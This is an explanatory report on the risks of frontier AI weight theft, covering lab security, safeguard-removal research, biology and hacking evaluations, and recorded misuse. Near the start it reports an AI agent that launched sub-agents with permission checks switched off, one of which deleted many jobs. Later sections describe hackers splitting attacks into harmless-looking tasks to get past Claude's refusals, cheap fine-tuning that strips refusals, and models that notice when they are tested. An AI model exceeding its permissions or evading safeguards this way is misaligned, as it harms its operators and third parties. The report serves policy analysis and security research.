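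Anthropic also expects the problem to grow, for three reasons. It keeps adding computers at suppliers whose security varies. It thinks attackers' skill is rising faster than the quality of defences. And as developers make it harder to use their models under a false name or to distill them, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The same report describes an incident relevant to the risk from insiders. An employee whose use of AI went unlogged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a large group of linked computers) with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents,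 but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Nobody tried to steal anything in this incident, but the same gap in monitoring would help an employee who did.

### A delayed model and 18,000 repairs

Anthropic has been moving people and money into security for most of 2026. From April it shifted about 150 product engineers to security work, and it later blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026). Engineers could return to their old jobs only after their team met set security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The background to these changes was unauthorised actions by Anthropic's own models more than fear of theft, though blocking outgoing traffic helps against both. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told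 Fortune that the industry still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks is partly to better protect its weights (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic has built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

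Losing six weeks matters in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But six weeks is too short to reach RAND's higher security levels, which require new hardware, changed buildings and vetted suppliers.

Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called the number representative of what companies across the industry find when they search with AI. The figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate trivial issues from ones that could have helped a thief reach the weights, or show how many flaws remain. It does show that a company with a strong reputation for caution had been running with thousands of weaknesses that people had not found.

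### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

Critics have questioned whether Anthropic kept even to ASL-3. In May 2025, about a week before announcing that it was applying ASL-3 to a new model, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's definition of these included anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research objected that a company should not weaken a standard just before it has to meet it.

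Later that year Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking the narrower version too. The standard still covered corporate espionage, but Anthropic runs Claude in other technology companies' data centres, and a determined team inside one of those companies would be very hard to stop. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 in its cloud environments without exceptions but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka's reading of the policy seems fair, but the facts that would settle the matter are confidential.

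Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. The new version keeps ASL-3 for Anthropic's own models but recommends much stronger security for the whole industry, namely SL4 and protection against insiders, even the chief executive. Anthropic has not committed to reaching that level if its competitors don't. It argues that some protections only make sense if everyone adopts them, but Mowshowitz thinks a company should try very hard to do whatever it says everyone should be required to do.

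Outside assessors can have commercial interests. Dan Lahav, a co-author of RAND's 2024 study, co-founded Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, which sells security assessments to frontier developers and governments. Lahav and two colleagues from Irregular also helped write the 2026 list of priorities. That paper discloses that several of its recommendations, including more auditing and more test break-ins, could expand the market for Irregular's services. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. A firm like Irregular benefits when clients think the threat is serious, whereas a developer usually benefits when clients think it is under control. These opposite incentives make it more believable when Anthropic and its outside critics both say that a major state could get in.

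### How much the size of the files helps

The size of a model's files helps the defender, because a thief has to go unnoticed for as long as it takes to send them. At 100 megabits a second, a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would take more than two and a half days.

Copying a terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, but data centres have far faster connections, and at 10 gigabits a second it takes 13 minutes. Copying is slow only if the company limits how fast data can leave. With a limit of 1 megabit a second, it would take three months. RAND therefore includes output limits enforced by hardware, which an intruder can't switch off remotely, among its requirements for SL4. Its experts argued heatedly about these limits, which some considered extremely useful and cheap and others thought would do little except get in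 the way of legitimate work.

The advantage of large file sizes is also shrinking. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that compressing the weights can greatly shorten the time needed to copy them out. File size also does not stop someone who can walk out with a storage device, so network limits need to be combined with guards and searches.

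### Secrets small enough to remember

Another target is the know-how for building new models, meaning the techniques and design ideas that make them better or cheaper. Most of it is not in the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's first study, concludes that this know-how is harder to guard than weights. Between 2012 and 2023, such ideas halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were 16 months out of date would need four times as many chips, or four times as long, to get the same result.

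A company can lock its weights in a few guarded systems, but its ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Someone can accidentally give one away in a conversation or at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to obtain such ideas. Their experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. File size offers no protection here, because a valuable idea may fit in a sentence. Cathedral's agents did not reach the weights when they got into Anthropic's meeting transcripts and Slack messages, but those are the kinds of records that contain ideas.

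The study sets out five security levels for insights, parallel to its levels for weights. The first two are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. At the top two levels, a company divides its projects so that few people know about all of the work, uses shielded rooms, vets staff to government standards and restricts researchers' travel and communication. Many researchers would hate these restrictions, which would also slow them down because they make progress partly by talking to each other. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure environments but has not announced measures this strict.

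For catastrophic risk, stolen ideas matter mainly if a state or a large company gets them. A terrorist group can run a stolen model but can't train a new one, even with good notes on how to do it. A rival with plenty of chips could use the ideas for years, long after any stolen copy was out of date. Stealing a model's weights also reveals some of the ideas, because an expert can work out part of how the model was made by studying it.

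### When both sides use AI to find flaws

RAND scored its attacks in 2024, before AI was good at finding weaknesses in software. Nicholas Carlini, a well-known hacker who works at Anthropic, had been sceptical of claims about AI and security. In March 2026 he showed a room of security experts the flaws he had found with Anthropic's models, including many in Linux, where he had never found one before. He said the balance between attackers and defenders over the past two decades "seems like it's probably coming to ...", according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*.

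Defenders have some advantages. A developer can search its own code, which most attackers can't see, and it can use its newest model months before anyone else has it. Once the developer fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it, not even a state that may have kept it secret for years. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs are the best evidence for this side of the argument.

But an attacker needs only one route in, and much of the software that a developer depends on belongs to other companies, which may be slow to fix it. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through a supplier's software. Anthropic is now replacing outside software with its own, some of it written by Claude, but it can't replace everything. The developers' head start in tools may not last either. The rud.is post suggests that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, is already about as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only.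 If that is right, criminals already have something close to the defenders' tools.

In the long run, a careful developer probably gains more from AI tools than its attackers do, at least for software that it controls. The next few years look worse. Criminals with good AI tools can attempt attacks that only states could carry out in 2024, so a company that meets every SL3 requirement on RAND's list may no longer be safe from the attackers that SL3 was designed to stop.

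Finding security flaws also doesn't stop an employee who already has permission to handle the weights from stealing them. A company can watch these employees more closely or give fewer people access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people have access, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought such a cut would be unnecessary or impossible.

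## Experiments on what a stolen model could be used for

A thief who gets past these defences still has to make the model answer harmful requests, run it somewhere, and use it to do something they couldn't do before. Researchers have tested parts of this process, but no public experiment has used a stolen frontier model. They have shown quite convincingly that the safeguards can be removed. It is harder to say how much harm the model then makes possible, and the answer differs between biology and hacking.

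### Removing the safeguards

Removing the refusals trained into a model can cost very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper, recounts an early demonstration in which researchers used ten harmful examples to undo the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. They did this through OpenAI's service for customers to adapt the model, without having its weights.

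*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. It scored each model from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but larger size doesn't seem to protect a model. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, while the 8-billion version reached 0.83 under the same type of attack.

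Frontier models are much larger still, and retraining one takes many chips and skilled engineers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, think this confines the danger from the largest models mainly to well-resourced groups. (They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.) But once one group has altered a model, it can publish the result for people who couldn't have altered it themselves. A pilot study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models that someone had already modified to remove them.

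### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain's team tested seven of them, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. One method, which the team tested by downloading a model that already had the defence, cut the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But that model scored about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version, so the defence had mostly made it less capable overall.

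Developers of defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the best of these defences fail after several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. They add that an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps.

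It is more promising to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available and say it does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. It has worked best for whole fields of science. It suits hacking less well, because attacking a computer takes largely the same knowledge as defending it. Casper and colleagues also describe a model trained without material on biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper.

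Even the durability of filtering is now in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that an ordinary, unfiltered model can be made to look just as resistant, with few resources, by changing how its weights are expressed mathematically. If that is right, filtering may do little to stop an attacker from teaching the model what it missed. None of these methods looks likely to delay a competent thief for long, so tests that developers and governments run with the safeguards off are the best guide to what a stolen model could do.

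### What it takes to run a copy

Developers of closed models don't publish how large their models are, so this estimate uses the open-weight Kimi K3 instead. Forkast reports a download size of about 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. To answer at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of the AI chips that run it. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes, enough to hold the model and leave about 0.7 terabytes for the conversations in progress.

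A server like this costs very roughly half a million dollars to buy. At an assumed rate of $5 per chip per hour, renting one would cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month. One server can handle many conversations at once. The table assumes 100 and includes only server costs.

| Conversations at once | Chips | Rough price | Who could obtain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | $500,000 | Small companies, organised criminals, a well-funded terrorist group |
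| 10,000 | 800 | $50 million | Large companies and most states |
| 1 million | 80,000 | $5 billion | A few states and the largest technology companies |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Long tasks take up more memory, and a model stored at a full byte per weight would need two such servers. But the first and last rows differ by so much more than this that the errors hardly matter. A million conversations would take about 200 megawatts, including cooling, and a data centre of that size would cost $7.6 billion at Epoch AI's price. Even DeepSeek would struggle to run a model on that scale, because it is short of chips.

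A small group that needs only one server might prefer to rent it. Renting leaves payment records, and the cloud company can cut the group off, but only if it notices what the group is running.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best public experiment on AI and hands-on biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory methods. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no instruction in the science.

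Of the 153 participants, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI blocked. Everyone got the same five tasks, which imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

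The main measure was how many people completed the middle three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result is uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of participants would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

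AI may have helped modestly with intermediate steps. In the AI group, 68.8% grew the cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. The researchers later divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. Hong's team also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

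Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' opinion of their tools fell over the eight weeks. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong. Better models tend to fix errors of that kind, though videos that demonstrate hand technique may stay useful for longer.

The laboratory was also a much easier place to work than a terrorist's would be. It already had the equipment and materials, and the participants did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. Even the nine who completed the core tasks did not show that they could have made a dangerous virus on their own.

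### Why other studies find more help

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers used eight sets of biosecurity-related problems and gave people up to 13 hours for the hardest. All the work was on a computer, and someone who can choose the right procedure on a screen may still contaminate the cells when carrying it out.

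The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found large effects. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also reported that novices "can succeed" at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but this doesn't show how many would have succeeded without it. That comparison matters because five people in Hong's trial finished without AI.

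These results are reasonably consistent if AI helps a great deal with planning and much less with manual work. The benefit should also depend on the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that scientists from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. A trained biologist who has never worked with viruses already has the manual skills that Hong's novices lacked. Such a person may gain more from a stolen model than either a beginner or a virologist, but the novice trials did not include people with this background.

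Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Some of the shortfall in such trials therefore comes from users failing to get good answers out of the model, and that part should shrink as people get more practice.

### What the companies' biological thresholds mean

AI companies' own judgements about when a model becomes dangerous in biology sound more alarming than the trial's results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

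A model crosses the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed it by April 2026, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on the model. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. More than a dozen experts who tried the model gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for the help it offered. They found that it saved a lot of time but was poor at distinguishing workable approaches from unworkable ones, according to *Section 2* of the summary. For a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept its predecessor's biological safeguards and said it held its judgement "with some uncertainty".

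A company treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it decides it can no longer safely assume that the model doesn't let novices build weapons, even if it hasn't shown that the model does. In Hong's trial, by contrast, the result counts as "no significant difference" unless the evidence that the model helps is strong. A model with a modest real effect could therefore easily cross the company's threshold without showing a significant effect in the trial. The trial also tested different models, since it was over before the end of August 2025, more than seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

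Anthropic rated the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". That rating is for a model that stays on Anthropic's computers with its protections working, including filters that check answers in real time and security against weight theft. After a theft, the relevant judgement is the earlier one, that the model without its protections could probably give significant help.

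### Hacking tests

The evidence on hacking is stronger, partly because a model can do the whole job itself and researchers can watch it succeed or fail. It is also changing much faster. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI needed harder tests.

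One of AISI's harder tests was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished in 6 of 10. AISI says the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower comes closer to physical harm than the other tests, but neither network had anyone defending it.

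AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better protected network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. For this test, AISI did not plant any route to the target. In December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the research department's Windows systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

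OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test, so the models were close to what a thief would have. But Help Net Security lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. No security team was watching. One of Windows' main protections for passwords was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first.

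The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation or evade a good security team. It also thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both points seem right. An attacker looking for any weak target has many to choose from, but one who wants a particular well-guarded target may still fail.

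Assessments of GPT-6 Astra differ on whether it can break into hardened systems. According to Mathrubhumi, OpenAI rated it the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking on the company's own scale, meaning that it can find and use unknown flaws in such systems without step-by-step guidance. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model got perfect scores in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but it did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in only 52% of tests of avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that reflects real conditions, alert defenders remain the best protection against a stolen model.

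None of these tests measured deaths or economic damage. Breaking into a company falls far short of a catastrophe unless the attacker can do it to very many companies at once or reach something like a power grid. But a thief who could repeat the attack for a few hundred dollars each time could afford to try.

### What a thief would gain over a free model

Hacking is the only area where anyone has directly measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for the leading open-weight models of mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for those released in most of 2025. The open-weight models' safeguards did little to hinder the testing, and AISI got past the few refusals by asking again.

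The results on The Last Ones show what those months are worth:

| Model | Weights | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best American models by July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

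Kimi K3 did about as well as a closed model released five months before it. On another test, of 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control of the target 20 times on average and Kimi K3 never did, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.)

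In July 2026, a criminal who stole the best American model would have had a far better hacking tool than anything available for free. The advantage would probably have lasted about half a year, which is plenty of time for a campaign of break-ins. It may not be enough for a biological attack, which could take longer to prepare. AISI warns against applying its estimate to other abilities, and nobody has published an equally careful one for biology.

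### The group that nobody has tested

The most worrying user of a stolen model is a group with some trained people, a few million dollars and most of a year. No published experiment has tested anything close to this. Hong's participants were beginners who could not work on the problem at home or together. AISI tested models without a human partner, and Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

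This gap could bias the evidence either way. A skilled team would catch a model's mistakes and get more out of it, and AISI describes its own results as a lower bound on what the models can do. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so tests may miss some dangerous abilities. On the other hand, the experiments leave out much of what makes a real attack hard, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention. Past biological attackers who had money and scientists failed largely because of practical problems.

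At the current pace of progress, the models tested in any careful trial with people will no longer be at the frontier when the results are published. Hong's team finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time the companies had replaced most of the models in the trial. A repeat with working biologists and a 2026 model would still be very useful, because an open-weight model of the same ability would probably be available to anyone by the time the results came out.

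## Misuse already seen, and what freely downloadable models show

The closest available evidence of what people would do with a stolen frontier model is the behaviour of two groups. Some people have misused models that a developer still controlled. Others have downloaded weights that a developer released for download, so they can do anything a thief could, but with a somewhat weaker model.

### Spies and criminals with Claude accounts

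In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

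The hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. These copies mapped networks, wrote code to exploit flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the riskier steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

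Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. They would have had the same problem with a stolen copy of the model.

Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims and the authorities. A critic at the security blog mbgsec (2025) objected that Anthropic had published no technical data that would let others investigate, and asked why Chinese spies would use an American service when they had plenty of Chinese models. Perhaps the Chinese models of the time weren't good enough, or perhaps the spies didn't much mind getting caught, since Anthropic could do little to them beyond closing their accounts.

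Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic picked them for being notable, not typical. (For scale, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse in the year to March 2026.)

| Who used Claude | What they attempted | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Break-ins at more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
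| Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data theft and extortion | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another company |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Espionage against about 50 organisations | Student data, citizens' records and several unknown flaws in a security product |
| One French-speaking activist | Break-ins at 42 organisations, many of them political | Access to at least 14 |
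| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test firing that apparently failed |

None of these people used Anthropic's best models. The Russian group still automated work that usually takes skilled staff, using AI agents to rewrite its malware until antivirus software stopped recognising it. The damage was serious, but nobody has shown that any of it amounted to a catastrophe, even by California's definition.

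In a case closer to theft, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed.

### Virologists and Anthropic's filters

The biological cases are harder to interpret, because the users were working scientists and Anthropic does not say that they meant harm. In May 2026 one of its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. They appeared from the paperwork to be civilian researchers, but they would have done the work at a military institute.

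The request came through a platform that served dozens of biologists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts it could find. The platform's operator was back within days, and then changed the software so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

The filters did better with a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. They blocked this kind of work on the stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of the weakest, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. With stolen weights, the same person could have used the strongest models for this work.

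### Which protections a thief would escape

Almost everything that stopped or slowed these users depended on the model running on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic's account bans, identity checks and filters would not apply to a stolen copy. The company also would not see attacks made with that copy, so it couldn't warn the victims.

The refusals trained into Claude would survive the theft, at least until the thief removed them. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, though it did worse when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces. The thief would also still have to contend with the victims' security teams, the police and the model's mistakes.

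However, the protections that a thief would escape are far from perfect. The activist ran a month-long campaign using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni engineers, they had built simulation tools that didn't need Claude. Theft therefore matters less than it would if criminals and spies couldn't use guarded models. It matters most where the filters are strong, such as in the most dangerous virus research.

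### Little recorded harm from open-weight models

It is hard to find serious harm that anyone has traced to an open-weight model. In about July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* noted that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse. A suggestive case has since appeared in Anthropic's September report. A Chinese researcher used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets, including 12 in Taiwan, and connected it to another model, which the researcher ran on an internal network. Anthropic does not say which model this was or how much it contributed.

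The record is thin partly because private use of a downloaded model is hard to detect. Anthropic knows about the Yemeni engineers because their questions reached its computers, but a developer sees nothing when someone runs a downloaded model privately. An investigator would have to seize the computer or somehow recognise the model's work in an attack. Secret use of stolen weights would be just as hard to trace.

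### How far behind the best open models are

By some measures, open-weight models had nearly caught up with closed ones by July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 57 on an index of nine tests of economically useful work, against 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older.

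Most other estimates of the lag are longer. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable as a closed model released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one released four months earlier. Epoch AI put the average overall lag for the first months of 2026 at four months. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind and thought it was at least four.

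The shortest estimate of open models' lag, a couple of weeks, is in the headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. This seems much too short for dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 was close to the best American models on general work but far behind them at exploiting flaws in Chrome. *How far behind are open models* also finds that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for.

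The best open model at hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, and the most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts it six to seven months behind the frontier in that skill. If that is right, the suggestion on rud.is that GLM-5.3 is about as capable as Mythos 5 is too generous, since Anthropic had Mythos 5 by June.

All these estimates measure the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. A thief's advantage depends instead on how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. The two figures are the same only if progress is steady. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict how soon open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

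### What a six-month lead is worth

The lag supports a good argument for worrying less about theft. Suppose an open-weight model matches each new closed model eight months after release, which is at the high end of the estimates for 2026. A thief who copies the closed model two months after release is ahead for six months. After that, the theft gives the thief no special ability, because anyone can download an equivalent model. With a four-month lag, the thief would be ahead for only two months.

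If that's right, anyone who thinks a stolen model would be disastrous should be nearly as worried about the open model that arrives a few months later. Theft brings the danger forward by those few months, during which it comes only from whoever has the stolen copy.

The arithmetic leaves out lasting access and repeated theft. A hacker who breaks into a thousand networks in month five may still be inside them in month nine. A spy who can steal one model may also be able to steal the next, and a spy who copied each new model two months after its release would never fall back to the level of freely downloadable models.

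The argument also assumes that developers keep releasing strong open models. Moonshot has commercial reasons to give its weights away. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that this can spread Kimi K3 far beyond the company's own computers. But the Centre for Future Generations says the Chinese government might restrain open releases to protect its strategic interests. If developers stopped releasing the best open models, a stolen model would keep its value for much longer. Restrictions on open-weight models would therefore make theft matter more, even if they were worth having for other reasons.

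### Three reasons the lead could matter more

Defenders need time to repair their software. AISI describes the lag as a chance for them to use the best closed models before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards. In the eight-month example, a theft cuts that time to two months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June 2026 that AI capable of crippling businesses and governments was "not years" but months away. On that timetable, losing six months could do serious harm.

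How much harm the lost time does depends on who has to make the repairs. A browser company can send its users a fix quickly, but a hospital with old equipment may take years. Defences in biology can also take years to build. Eight months would not be enough to prepare for a new virus, so losing six of them would make less difference than in software.

Another reason is that most estimates count from the date a closed model is released, but its developer has the model before then. In the example, a thief who took it three months before release would be ahead for 11 months, not six. The most capable models may also never go on general sale. In CAISI's July tests of attacks on Chrome's code, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, and 21% for GLM-5.2. The criminal who looked for an unreleased Claude model apparently knew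 that unreleased models can offer a bigger advantage.

This matters less if the thief is a state with good models of its own, because it gains only the difference between the stolen model and its own best model, which may not be public. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios it was quite possible that China had private models that were "really, really good".

The last reason is that AI can speed up AI research. Amodei cited AI's growing ability to improve itself when he called for slower development in September 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. If a stolen model let a rival's researchers work one and a half times as fast, they would do nine months' work in six. They would keep the extra three months of progress even after everyone else could download an equally good model.

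The speed-up in this example is invented, and the real one could be much smaller if the rival is short of chips for experiments. It would not help a terrorist group. A company can also get some of the benefit without stealing weights. Anthropic says that Alibaba used fraudulent Claude accounts to help design new models and build training environments, as well as for distillation. But for a state or a large company with plenty of chips, the speed-up is the best reason to think that a short lead could have lasting effects.

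### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

For years, anyone with the hardware has been able to run fairly capable models without working safeguards, and no known catastrophe has followed. This is evidence that such models are not enough, on their own, to let a malicious amateur kill thousands of people.

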